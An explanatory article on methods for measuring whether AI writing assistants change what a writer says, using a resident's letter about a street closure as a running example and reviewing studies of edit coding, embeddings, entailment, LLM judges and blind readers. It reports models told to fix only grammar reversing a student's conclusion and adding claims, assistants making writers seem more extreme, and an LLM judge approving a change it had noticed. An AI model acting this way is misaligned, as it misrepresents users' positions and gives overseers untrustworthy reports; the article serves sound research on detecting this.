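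Alternatively, researchers can ask all participants how they would use a chatbot before assigning them to groups. Among those who said they would use it heavily, researchers can then compare the people who got one with the people who didn't. Abdulhai and colleagues almost collected the data needed for this comparison. They asked all participants how often they used language models for writing, but asked only those with the chatbot which uses they considered appropriate, from checking grammar to writing the entire essay.

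### The same writer twice

Random assignment can show that an assistant makes letters more favourable to the closure on average, but not how it affected the resident's letter, because it may have shifted some letters in her group a lot and others not at all. The best comparison for her letter is something she wrote herself. Röttger and colleagues, for example, had all their writers produce their own paragraph before seeing one from the AI.

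However, writing a whole letter alone probably commits her to her position even more than stating it beforehand does. If the assistant then offers a passage about children walking to school, she will weigh it against a finished argument rather than the vague annoyance about vans she had an hour earlier.

The experiment on timing by Qin and colleagues offers some support for this. Participants who had to think of at least three ideas before using the model shared less vocabulary with it than those who had it from the start, and they felt more ownership of their ideas. Some of the difference in vocabulary was almost guaranteed, because the ideas they wrote before using the model couldn't have come from it. The researchers also gave participants a health claim to support, so nobody had a position to change. Still, having three ideas of one's own probably makes some difference to how one treats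 a fourth.

Having people write alone first therefore helps detect changes they didn't notice, but it is poorly suited to detecting changes in what they intended to say. If the resident's view is settled and the assisted letter departs from it, the letter's message has probably changed while her view has not. If the study finds no change in intentions, the reason may be that she had already thought the issue through before using the assistant.

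Reversing the order creates a different problem, because a draft written after using the assistant is hardly a fair sample of what the writer would have produced without ever having it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), 54 people wrote essays over three sessions, and 18 of them returned for a fourth on topics they had already written about. In that session, those who had used a language model worked alone, and those who had worked alone used the model. The former model users still favoured its vocabulary when they wrote without it. However, the 18 people were a very small group, and they were divided between the two orders.

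Researchers can avoid both problems by giving each person different things to write, which works well for some purposes. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people were each randomly assigned two personal texts to write alone and four others, such as a eulogy or an apology, to edit from AI drafts. Software that compares style placed the edited texts closer to AI writing than to the writer's own, although the writers thought the edited texts sounded just as much like them as their unaided ones. The researchers acknowledge that two texts, on different tasks, may be too few to capture someone's style. Style carries over to some degree from an apology to a eulogy, but a position doesn't carry over from one topic to another, so the resident's unaided letter about library hours gives no clue to what she would have said about the closure.

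### How far apart two unassisted drafts are

Even a perfect record of what the resident wrote alone captures only one of the letters she might have written. On another day she might have begun with the lack of parking, left out a reason, or been in a better mood. Before attributing a difference to the assistant, a researcher needs to know how much two of the resident's unassisted letters would differ.

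One way to find out is to have everyone write a first letter alone, and then have chance decide who writes a second one alone and who writes it with the assistant. Suppose that readers score each letter from 0 (oppose) to 100 (support), and these invented results come back:

| Second letter | Average distance from the first | Average shift towards support |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 9 points | 1 point |
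| Written with the assistant | 14 points | 12 points |

Movements in opposite directions cancel out in the average shift but not in the average distance. A study that reports only how different the assisted drafts were will therefore show a difference even when the assistant did nothing. The distance between the two unassisted letters, here 9 points, is the difference to expect without the assistant.

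The shifts give a better estimate of how far the assistant moved people, which is 12 minus 1, or 11 points towards support. Subtracting the distances, 14 minus 9, gives 5 points, but distances don't add up in that way. The 11 points are the effect on people who have already written one letter alone, which may be smaller than the effect on people who haven't.

The same figures help in judging a single letter. If the resident's assisted letter scores 12 points above her own, the difference is not far outside the variation among letters people write unaided, so it would be rash to attribute it to the assistant. A difference of 40 points would be stronger evidence that the assistant had an effect.

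Choosing the interval between the two letters involves the same compromise as asking about intentions weeks ahead. If the resident writes the second letter straight after the first, she may nearly copy it, which would make her seem more consistent than she is. A gap of a week or two is probably reasonable.

Letters by the same person vary in content as well as in score. If a fifth of residents drop one of their reasons when they write a second letter alone, a missing complaint about signposts in an assisted letter is weak evidence that the assistant removed it. A change of sides is much stronger evidence that the assistant altered the message, if hardly anyone changes sides when writing alone.

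## Comparing the drafts: which edits change meaning

Suppose the resident wrote one letter to the council by herself and another with the assistant a week later, and almost no sentence is the same in both. Most of the differences are probably harmless, but someone has to pick out the ones that change what she commits herself to. Software can compare thousands of drafts in minutes, but people have to compare some by hand to check whether it is right.

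### Sorting edits by hand

Many schemes for classifying edits descend from one that Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published in 1981. Guislain (1988) describes it in *Revision*, a review of research on how writers revise. It separates surface changes, which neither add nor remove information, from text-base changes, which do. Each of these divides in two:

| Type of change | What it covers | Example |
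|---|---|---|
| Surface: formal | Spelling, punctuation, format, tense, number, modality | "closeing" becomes "closing" |
| Surface: meaning-preserving | Paraphrase | "My shopping comes by van" becomes "A van delivers my shopping" |
| Text-base: microstructure | Content that would not affect a summary of the text | The letter now mentions that the van comes on Tuesdays |
| Text-base: macrostructure | Content that would alter a summary | The letter no longer objects to the closure |

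In the summary test, a coder sums up each draft in a sentence or two. If the summaries differ, at least one edit has changed the gist.

The scheme has two weaknesses for judging an AI assistant. It classes a change in modality (words such as "may", "must" and "will") as a formal change, like spelling. Changing "the closure may ruin the bakery" to "the closure will ruin the bakery" could then count as a surface edit, although it makes the claim much firmer. The summary test also misses reversals of minor points. If the edited letter praises the signposts that the resident complained about, a two-sentence summary might be the same, but she would still want to know.

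Later researchers adapted the scheme to their own material so often that *UNIT* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2025) counted 24 taxonomies with 232 categories between them. One of the closest to the resident's letter comes from *A Corpus of Annotated Revisions for Studying Argumentative Writing* (Zhang, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017), which covers opinion essays. Its taxonomy divides content changes into claims, reasoning, rebuttals, evidence and everything else, so it separates edits to the writer's position from edits to the support for it. It doesn't record the direction of an edit, so a strengthened claim and a reversed one get the same label.

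The number of edits is a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024) labelled 11,648 sentence edits in 314 revised scientific papers. On average, the papers had 18 edits per 100 original sentences, and 11 of those edits affected a fact, a piece of evidence or a claim. But the most heavily edited papers often had few such edits, and the researchers suggest that these papers' authors were mainly fixing the language.

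### How well coders agree

Researchers usually report agreement between coders as a score on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The most common is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance makes a large difference when a category is rare. Daxenberger and Gurevych had three people label 1,995 Wikipedia edits for *A Corpus-Based Study of Edit Categories in Featured and Non-Featured Wikipedia Articles*. The labellers agreed 96% of the time on whether an edit was a paraphrase, but the kappa was only 0.31, because paraphrases were so rare that random guesses with the same share of paraphrases would have agreed about 94% of the time.

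Agreement over all 21 categories was 0.67. A few categories, such as changes to a page's formatting code, scored even lower than paraphrase. But the labellers often confused paraphrases with changes of information, which is the distinction that matters most here. When an editor replaced "several" with "many", two labellers called it a paraphrase and the third called it a change of information. When "will not terminate" became "does not terminate", one labeller chose paraphrase, one change of information and one grammar.

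Yang, Halfaker and colleagues had similar difficulty classifying the purposes of Wikipedia edits in *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia*. They define clarification as explaining an existing point without adding new information, and their coders identified it much less reliably than vandalism. Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic, was 0.39 for clarification and 0.89 for vandalism.

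Coders seem to agree more when the categories are simpler and when they have more training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two coders practised on five files and discussed their disagreements. On ten new files, their agreement was 0.84 when they chose between surface and content, and 0.71 when they used all eight detailed categories. Ruan and colleagues reached 0.78 after 15 hours of training, further discussion and a second attempt at the practice documents. When Lan and colleagues gave the same scheme to three other people, with two rounds of practice and a different set of papers, agreement was 0.29. A team that reuses a published study's categories may therefore get much lower agreement than the study reported.

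### Listing the claims

Sorting edits works best when most of each sentence survives. An assistant that rewrites the whole letter leaves few edits to sort, because the coder can't tell which old phrase became which new one. It is easier to compare what the two letters claim:

1. Split each draft into claims. A claim is anything the council could accept or reject by itself, including the position, each reason, any conditions and any requests.
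2. List the claims in the two drafts separately, preferably using different people who don't know which draft had help. Otherwise the first list tends to shape the second.
3. Match the claims that are about the same thing, even if they share no words.
4. Mark each one as kept, dropped, added, strengthened, weakened or reversed.
5. Have a second coder repeat the work on at least a sample, and report how often the two agreed before they discussed their differences.

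For the fourth step, *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) suggests looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. If "roughly 1.5 percent water" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent fits the first claim and falsifies the second. The edit has strengthened the claim, and a coder can establish this without knowing how much water there is. To find claims that an edit has weakened, the coder looks for a situation that the rewrite allows and the original rules out.

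The resident's two letters might give the following result:

| Written alone | Written with the assistant | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| I oppose the closure unless deliveries are still allowed. | I support the closure, with provision for deliveries. | Reversed |
| There is nowhere else to unload. | The area offers no alternative unloading space. | Kept |
| Lorries sometimes use the street as a short cut. | Lorries constantly use the street as a short cut. | Strengthened |
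| The closure would ruin the bakery. | The closure could affect the bakery. | Weakened |
| The new signposts are confusing. | (nothing) | Dropped |
| (nothing) | A quieter street would be safer for children. | Added |

The first row is a reversal only if the council refuses to exempt deliveries, so a coder has to consider a conditional claim under each outcome.

It is better to report the writer's position separately from her reasons, because a single count (the assistant changed four of her five claims) gives the signposts as much weight as her position. The researcher can weight the reasons using the importance ratings the writer gave before writing. If she rated unloading 5, the bakery 3, the lorries 2 and the signposts 1, dropping the signposts removes a quarter of her reasons but only 9% of their total importance (1 ÷ 11).

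Coders should also mark pairs of letters that people wrote alone, to find out how often each kind of change occurs without an assistant.

### Rules for the hard cases

Edits to hedges are the hardest to classify, because the same word can express doubt or politeness. "Perhaps the council could exempt delivery vans" is a polite request, and deleting "perhaps" doesn't change the request. "Perhaps the bakery will close" is a prediction that the writer isn't sure about. A workable rule is to count an edit to a hedge as a change in meaning when the hedge limits how sure the writer is that something is true, and to ignore the edit when the hedge softens a request.

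Only some edits to emphasis affect the meaning. Changing "a serious danger" to "a danger" weakens the claim, because even a minor danger would now make it true. Capital letters, exclamation marks and repetition add emphasis without changing what would count as evidence against the claim.

Reordering a draft can leave every claim intact. The resident might write that the closure would make the street quieter but block her deliveries, or that it would block her deliveries but make the street quieter. A coder would mark all the claims as kept, but the second version may sound more favourable to the closure. It therefore makes sense to record changes of order separately and let blinded readers judge whether they matter.

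Tone is part of the wording, but it's hard to change tone without also changing the writer's stated judgment. "This plan is ridiculous" and "This plan has some shortcomings" differ in politeness and in how bad the writer considers the plan. Only the difference in judgment belongs in the list of claims.

An assistant may also replace the writer's experience with a general claim. "My shopping comes by van" might become "Most households now rely on regular deliveries", which supports the same position. The edit removes evidence that only the resident could give and makes her responsible for a statistic she may never have checked. Coding it as one claim dropped and one added records both effects, while coding it as "kept" would miss them. Such replacements seem to be common. In the essays on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on the chatbot used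 more statistical arguments and expert opinion than people who wrote alone.

Researchers need to settle these rules before they code the letters they will report on. The assistant made one change to the resident's letter under a rule that counts only the position, but five under a rule that counts every claim. Published schemes differ just as much. Daxenberger and Gurevych treat every insertion or deletion of text, including the removal of "perhaps", as affecting the meaning. A coder following Faigley and Witte could classify the same deletion as a change in modality, which their scheme counts as a surface change.

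A researcher who chooses after seeing the results can make the assistant look harmless or dangerous, even though neither choice is dishonest. Researchers usually guard against this by developing the rules on a few practice letters, writing them down with examples, and leaving the practice letters out of the results.

### The same essays revised by students and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models edit 86 student essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. In 2021 the students had written opinion pieces about self-driving cars for an imagined local newspaper, then revised them after an expert commented on each draft. The comparison is unusually good because the models worked from the same drafts and comments as the students.

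The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Each received five kinds of instruction:

- improve the essay generally
- make only the necessary corrections
- fix the grammar without changing the content
- complete the essay
- expand on its ideas.

The models changed the students' grammar far more than the students did:

| | Students' own revisions | Models, general revision | Models, necessary corrections only |
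|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically changed by less than 5% | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically changed by less than 5% | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |

Asking the assistant to edit with restraint made surprisingly little difference. When a draft loses pronouns, it has often lost "I" and "my", and with them the writer's own experience. But the pronoun count also falls when "it" becomes "the car", so the count alone can't distinguish the two changes.

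The models also used more emotional language. Positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' revisions mostly changed these counts by no more than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models were making critical essays more optimistic. That would explain the increase in positive words better than the increase in negative ones. A count of emotional words also doesn't show which side of the argument those words support.

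To judge whether the meaning changed, it's necessary to read the edits. In the sentence about whether America was ready for self-driving cars, Claude Haiku had been told to correct only the grammar. Claim by claim, its edit did the following:

| Student's draft | After the grammar edit | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reversed |
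| "perhaps America is not ready" | America is not ready | Strengthened |
| (nothing) | It will be ready once the cars can be introduced efficiently | Added |
| (nothing) | The transition will last until production costs fall | Added |

The reversal is easy to miss because the two clauses have the same structure and nearly the same vocabulary. The edit replaced "cons" with "drawbacks" and "perks" with "benefits", and also swapped their positions.

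Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models often changed an essay's conclusion, even when asked for minimal or grammatical edits. They support this with a qualitative reading and a few examples. A stronger test would list the claims in all 86 essays and count how many each model reversed.

The instructions also complicate the comparison. If an expert's comments ask for better evidence or clearer reasoning, a model told to fix only the grammar can't follow both the comments and the instruction. Some of the added content may come from following the comments, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models changed emotional language even more without the comments. Asking a model to "complete" a finished essay almost guarantees new content, so the results for that instruction are of little use for understanding ordinary editing.

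The students could change whatever they liked, but they clearly changed less than models told to make only the necessary corrections. We can tell how much of the models' rewriting changed the message only as far as the automatic measures can detect it.

### Comparing word counts

One of these measures, *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Let P(w) and Q(w) be the shares of the two texts made up by the word w, and let M(w) be the average of the two shares. Then, adding up over all the words:

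JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w) ÷ M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w) ÷ M(w)]

The result is 0 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common.

In "I oppose the closure" and "I support the closure", each word makes up a quarter of its sentence. The three words in common have the same share in both sentences, so they contribute nothing. "Oppose" has a share of ¼ in one sentence and 0 in the other, which averages ⅛, so it contributes ½ × ¼ × log₂ 2, or 0.125. "Support" contributes the same, so the total is 0.25.

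| Original | Edited | Divergence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I oppose the closure | I support the closure | 0.25 | Reversed |
| I oppose the closure | I object to the closure | 0.33 | Kept |
| The perks outweigh the cons | The cons outweigh the perks | 0 | Reversed |

The faithful paraphrase gets the highest score and a complete reversal gets zero because the formula is designed to measure vocabulary and ignore word order.

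In the re-editing experiment, the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged about 0.48 on general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. These figures are good evidence that the models replaced far more of the writers' vocabulary than the writers did, but they aren't evidence about the position an essay takes.

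Anyone comparing scores between studies should check how the researchers calculated them. Some software reports the square root of the divergence, which would turn 0.25 into 0.5, and some uses natural logarithms, which lower the maximum from 1 to about 0.69.

### Comparing embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and treat a low similarity as a large difference in meaning.

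Abdulhai and colleagues computed embeddings of each essay before and after revision, using a small model called MiniLM, and repeated the analysis with other embedding models. They plotted the results in two dimensions and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for AI revisions were long, mostly parallel, and ended in a region that contained no essays by people. The longest arrows came from asking an AI model to complete or expand an essay, but even grammar edits produced shifts that the researchers considered worrying.

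They interpret the parallel arrows as essays moving towards a shared meaning. But the arrows would look much the same if the models had imposed a shared style, with fewer pronouns, more adjectives and more formal vocabulary, without changing any writer's position. The plotting method, principal component analysis, may exaggerate the effect. It finds the directions in which the essays differ most, and if half the essays are in a chatbot's style, one of those directions is likely to represent that difference in style.

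An embedding can change a lot when a text's style changes but only a little when its meaning is reversed. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan used MiniLM to identify who wrote each message, with 38.5% accuracy. When they shuffled the words in each message, accuracy fell only to 36.0%, while the accuracy of a model designed to recognise style fell from 71.0% to 20.5%. MiniLM evidently relies mostly on which words a text contains. Swapping "perks" and "cons" keeps the same words, whereas a formal paraphrase replaces many of them.

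Malik and Awan also found that semantic similarity between messages and their AI rewrites stayed high, and concluded that rewriting mainly changes style. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at shifts between embeddings and concluded that rewriting changes meaning. They studied different texts and models, so both could be right. But researchers can't tell whether a distance is large or small until they know what distance a harmless paraphrase would produce.

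Several recent tests compare paraphrases with negations. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives a single, very simple example using a headline about a polar bear study and obesity. Most of the embedding models tested placed the headline at least as close to its own negation as to another headline that people had rated as almost identical in meaning.

*The Sound of Absence* (2026) tests models that match descriptions to sound recordings, and uses a ratio that would work just as well for letters:

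normalized affinity = (similarity to the opposite − similarity to an unrelated text) ÷ (similarity to a paraphrase − similarity to an unrelated text)

A useful measure of meaning should give a result well below 1. The two kinds of model tested gave 1.07 and 1.05, so a description was slightly closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase. In the first kind of model, adding or removing a negation moved the embedding only 30% as far as replacing one sound with another, and in the second only 12% as far. These figures come from short descriptions of sounds. They show what to test for, but a researcher still has to run the test on letters to a council.

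Embeddings do contain information about negation, even though the distance between them can fail to show it. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) examined the numbers that make up embeddings from a model called BERT and found 13 that responded strongly to negation and others that responded to intensifiers such as "very". An overall distance combines all the numbers, so the few that record a reversal can have little effect on it when hundreds of others record topic and style. A classifier trained to detect reversals might do better.

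### Calibrating a distance

Before using a distance to judge an assistant, a researcher can measure it on letters where the answer is already known. Each original letter needs at least four companions:

- a faithful paraphrase in the assistant's usual style, which people have checked claim by claim
- a copy with one claim reversed and everything else left alone
- a paraphrase in the assistant's style that also reverses the claim
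- an unrelated letter.

The paraphrases need to reword the text as thoroughly as the assistant does. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from two collections of paraphrases. Average vocabulary similarity was 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second, where 1 means identical. They expected the first to be easier, because a model that only matches shared words will recognise those paraphrases. An assistant that rewrites every sentence produces pairs more like the second.

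Suppose the resident's original letter has a similarity of 0.82 to the faithful paraphrase, 0.96 to the copy with her position reversed and 0.10 to a letter about library hours. The normalized affinity is (0.96 − 0.10) ÷ (0.82 − 0.10), or about 1.2. If her assisted letter then scores 0.80, we can't tell from that score whether her message changed, because a faithful paraphrase would score about the same and a paraphrase that reverses her position may well do so too.

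If the scores of faithful and unfaithful paraphrases overlap heavily, no cutoff will separate them. The distance can still measure how heavily an assistant rewrites, but not whether it changed the meaning.

### Checking entailment in both directions

Entailment is closer to what a claim-by-claim coder does. One statement *entails* another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Language models trained for this task take a pair of statements and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Asking in both directions gives most of the marks in the hand-coding scheme:

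| Original entails edited version | Edited version entails original | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Yes | No | Weakened |
| No | Yes | Strengthened |
| No, they contradict each other | No, they contradict each other | Reversed |
| No | No | A different claim: one dropped and one added |

"Lorries constantly use the street" entails "Lorries sometimes use the street", but not the other way round, so the assistant strengthened that claim.

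Li and colleagues deliberately altered the meaning of sentences, used an entailment model to compare them with the originals, and kept only the pairs that the model classified as contradictory with more than 90% confidence. Two people examined 200 of these pairs and agreed that the meaning differed in at least 98% of them. So a high-confidence contradiction label seems trustworthy, at least for single sentences. However, almost every pair had been altered on purpose, so the check doesn't show how often the model would wrongly flag a faithful paraphrase, or how many real changes it would miss.

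The method also fails on whole letters. If the new version adds a sentence about children, the original no longer entails it. If the new version drops the signposts, it no longer entails the original. Almost any two letters would therefore count as different. The method works better on matched claims, but someone has to list them first. Requests also need rewording, because "Please exempt delivery vans" is neither true nor false, whereas "The council should exempt delivery vans" is a claim a person can accept or deny.

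Two sentences can be logically consistent and still read as opposing positions. In writing about self-driving cars, "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "The cons do not outweigh the perks" are both true if the two sides balance exactly, so a strictly logical model would not classify them as contradictory. Most readers would take the first as a case against the cars and the second as a case for them.

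### Asking a language model to judge

A general language model can be used to check whether the meaning changed between the two full letters. This is convenient, and Abdulhai and colleagues used one to classify the essays' positions in their 100-person trial. The model's reliability depends heavily on the question and on how much else in the text has changed.

Kaliutau tested this with 80 short passages. In each, he changed one phrase so that the passage claimed something different, for example from "often" to "always" or from "some streams" to "all streams". Gemma 4 31B, a language model, then reworded the rest of the passage but left the altered sentence exactly as it was. Four models, including Gemma itself, judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. They should have rejected all of them, but they approved the following:

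| Judge | One phrase changed | Same change, rest reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |

All four judges did worse when the surrounding text was different, as it usually is in an AI rewrite. DeepSeek detected the change in one passage but approved the passage anyway, describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". It applied a looser rule than Kaliutau's for what counts as a change in meaning, much as the Wikipedia labellers did with "several" and "many".

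With the checklist, the judges had to examine each factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency and cause, and reject any change of certainty. This removed nearly all the errors for three of the judges, which suggests that the vague question caused much of the problem. But a judge could also get a perfect score here by rejecting everything that had been reworded. The test included 77 harmless passages that differed from the original only by a heading, and GLM rejected 8 of them when using the checklist. It included no faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so the rate of false alarms on ordinary rewriting is unknown. Kaliutau closely examined 24 of the reworded passages and found possible changes beyond the planted one in 20 of them, so the judges may have rejected some passages because of those other changes. All four judges are fairly small or cheap models, and a stronger one might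 need less help.

A researcher can estimate both kinds of error by mixing letters with planted changes and faithful paraphrases in among the real ones, without telling the judge which are which. The two error rates then make it possible to correct the judge's count:

share of letters really changed = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge detects 80% of the planted changes and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful paraphrases. It flags 38% of the assisted letters when comparing each with a letter the same person wrote alone. Among people who wrote both letters alone, it flags 17%. Correcting for the judge's errors changes these shares to 40% and 10%, so the assistant's estimated effect is 30 percentage points, compared with 21 before correction.

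The accuracy of the correction depends on how the researcher plants the changes. Planting them in otherwise untouched letters will probably make the detection rate too high, as it was for all four of Kaliutau's judges, and the corrected figure will then understate how many of the assisted letters changed in meaning.

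## Asking blind readers what the writer believes

The clerk who sorts the replies will read only the resident's letter, without her earlier draft or a list of matched claims, and decide which pile it belongs in. Comparing drafts can show that the assistant reordered her points or made her tone warmer, but not whether anyone would take her for a supporter as a result. To find that out, a researcher has to ask people to read the letter.

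The resident can't replace those readers because she knows what she meant and may read that meaning into a sentence that doesn't convey it. Bhat and colleagues also found that writers did not notice the assistant's influence and felt in full control of the text.

### How well readers recover a view

Readers misjudge writers even when no AI is involved. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) surveyed more than 16,000 people about public comments on Facebook. Some had written a comment and reported what they intended. Others had replied to one and reported what they thought its writer intended. On a scale from 1 to 5, writers rated their intention to express an opinion at 3.4 on average, while repliers perceived it at 3.8. These averages come from different comments because too few people responded to match both sides of the same conversation. Still,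 some gap between what people mean and what others think they mean is normal, so an expression gap in assisted letters suggests a problem with the assistant only if it is larger than the gap in letters people write alone.

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) is a closer parallel to the clerk's task because it used both a text and its writer's own answer. Two of the researchers read tweets by 1,129 Americans about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines, and labelled each tweet's writer as for, against or neutral. The team compared these labels with the same people's survey answers. The labellers almost always recognised people who opposed Trump or supported masks. But they recognised almost none of the people whose survey answers were neutral, partly because they mostly used "neutral" for tweets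 that gave no sign of a view.

The labellers also recorded how sure they were. When both were very sure, they agreed on nearly every tweet. On lockdown tweets where neither was very sure, their agreement score was only 0.40. Some of the difficult tweets came from parents who were exhausted by homeschooling, many of whom still supported the lockdowns. Readers could likewise misread a resident who complains at length about her deliveries. Opinion letters should be easier to judge than tweets because their writers are trying to state a position, but undecided writers will probably remain the hardest to recognise.

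### Running the test

For the letters to the council, the procedure might be:

1. Remove the names, mix the assisted and unassisted letters, and give each reader a random selection that never includes two letters by the same person.
2. Ask what the writer wants the council to do, from 0 (keep the street open) to 100 (close it), with a separate box for "I can't tell".
3. Ask how firmly the writer holds that view.
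4. Ask how sure the reader is of having understood it.
5. Ask whether the writer would still want the closure if the council could not exempt deliveries.
6. Only then ask about clarity, tone and what the writer seems to be like.

Readers answer the question about deliveries after giving their rating, because they can infer from it which detail to look for. But without that question, nobody would learn that the resident's note and her letter differ most when an exemption proves impossible.

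Each letter needs several readers. Suppose ratings of the same letter have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average with n readers is then 20 ÷ √n, or 8.9 points with five readers and 6.3 with ten. The difference between two letters with ten readers each has a standard error of 8.9 points, so ten readers per letter are too few to establish that one person's letter moved by 10 points. An average over hundreds of writers can reveal much smaller shifts.

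Readers shouldn't know which letters were written with AI help. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 participants judged a fictitious author to be less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable when they learned that AI had written the text. It is less clear whether a label would also change what readers think a letter asks for, but withholding it avoids that risk.

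It may also help to have one group of readers judge the message and another judge the writer. Röttger and colleagues had each reader rate ten paragraphs on 29 dimensions, for a total of 290 ratings. Writers who seemed more extreme also seemed more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Sentences without hedges may sound both clearer and more extreme. But a reader who has just found a paragraph clear might also rate its writer as more certain, whatever the paragraph says. If one group rated clarity and another rated stance, and the same paragraphs still scored high on both clarity and extremity, the link would have to come from the text.

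### The British experiment

In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, each of the 1,501 writers gave opinions on three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for eligible citizens. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI paragraphs from the writer's rating, bullet points or paragraph. A separate group of 10,017 people read the paragraphs, with about ten readers for each.

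Writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63.0% of the time. The 29 dimensions cover much more than what a writer believes, so it helps to sort the results by what they concern:

| What the rating concerns | Examples | Change with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Extremity, confidence, openness to changing one's views | More extreme (+4.5), more confident (+7.8), less open |
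| Message or wording | Informativeness, relevance | More informative (+23.4), more relevant |
| Wording | Clarity | Clearer |
| The person | Knowledge, emotions, education, income, race | More knowledgeable and positive, and more likely to be educated, wealthy and white |

Of the shifts reported here with a figure, the rise in informativeness is by far the largest, but it is hard to interpret. An assistant can make a paragraph more informative by adding reasons the writer never gave, which changes the message, or by stating the writer's own reasons more clearly, which may not. Readers who see only one paragraph can't tell which happened. Someone would have to match the claims in the two paragraphs, as in a comparison of drafts.

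Seeming wealthier or better educated could matter a great deal in a job application, but it doesn't show that a writer's message changed. The resident could sound better educated and still oppose the closure. The clearest evidence about the message therefore comes from the shifts in extremity and confidence. These shifts are modest on average, and the averages don't show how many writers came across very differently.

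Their statistical models accounted for some readers giving higher ratings than others, but not for ratings of the same paragraph tending to be similar, because the fuller models did not converge reliably. The margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. With thousands of paragraphs, this is unlikely to change the main findings, but it could matter for a borderline result.

Readers' impressions shifted about half as far when the model had the writer's full paragraph as when it had a rating or bullet points. Extremity increased most with bullet points. That may be because the researchers asked for "key reasons" for the opinion, and such a list tends to leave out the doubts and concessions that a person includes in a paragraph.

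### Warnings, prompts and reranking

The general warnings came in three versions, and they failed to make people edit more. One version told writers that AI makes writing clearer and more relevant, another that it makes writers seem more extreme and less open, and the third made all four points. Writers had to acknowledge the notice before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. They still preferred the AI version, even when they had just read about effects that people in the main study disliked.

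Next, the researchers tried to change the model's output. They recruited 769 writers and 2,543 readers, and the model always worked from bullet points. Without any intervention, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. In one intervention, the researchers added 113 words to the model's instructions, telling it that AI assistance makes people sound more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's position. This produced no statistically significant reduction (p = 0.08).

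*Reranking* worked better. The model wrote several candidate paragraphs, and two further models, trained on the readers' ratings from the main study, predicted how readers would judge them. One predicted the stance that readers would see in each candidate. The other used the bullet points to predict the stance they would see in the writer's own paragraph. The software then calculated:

shift = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |own paragraph's predicted stance − 50|

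A positive shift makes the writer look more extreme. The software multiplied positive shifts by 0.688, the share of writers in the main study who had objected to looking more extreme, and negative shifts by 0.448, the share who had objected to looking more moderate. It then ignored the sign and chose the candidate with the smallest result. If the writer's own paragraph had a predicted stance of 70, a candidate at 78 would score 5.5 (8 × 0.688) and one at 60 would score 4.5 (10 × 0.448). The software would choose the one at 60, although it is further from 70.

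With reranking, writers seemed only 3.4 points more extreme, a reduction of more than half. But the share who strictly preferred the AI paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Reranking also shrank the effects that writers liked, by about 27% for confidence and clarity and 17% for knowledge. Confidence is part of the message, though, so a writer who likes sounding surer than they are still ends up claiming more than they believe.

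The formula does not detect when a candidate reverses the writer's position. If the writer's own paragraph is at 70, a candidate with a predicted stance of 30 is equally far from the midpoint, so it would get a perfect score of zero while arguing for the opposite side. A model that works from a writer's reasons will probably seldom do this. But the same limitation applies to any result about extremity, including the 4.5 points in the main study. If readers placed the resident's own letter at 30 and her assisted letter at 70, her extremity would not have changed. Measuring extremity is useful because supporters and opponents would cancel out in a plain average, but a study should also report how often a text crosses the midpoint.

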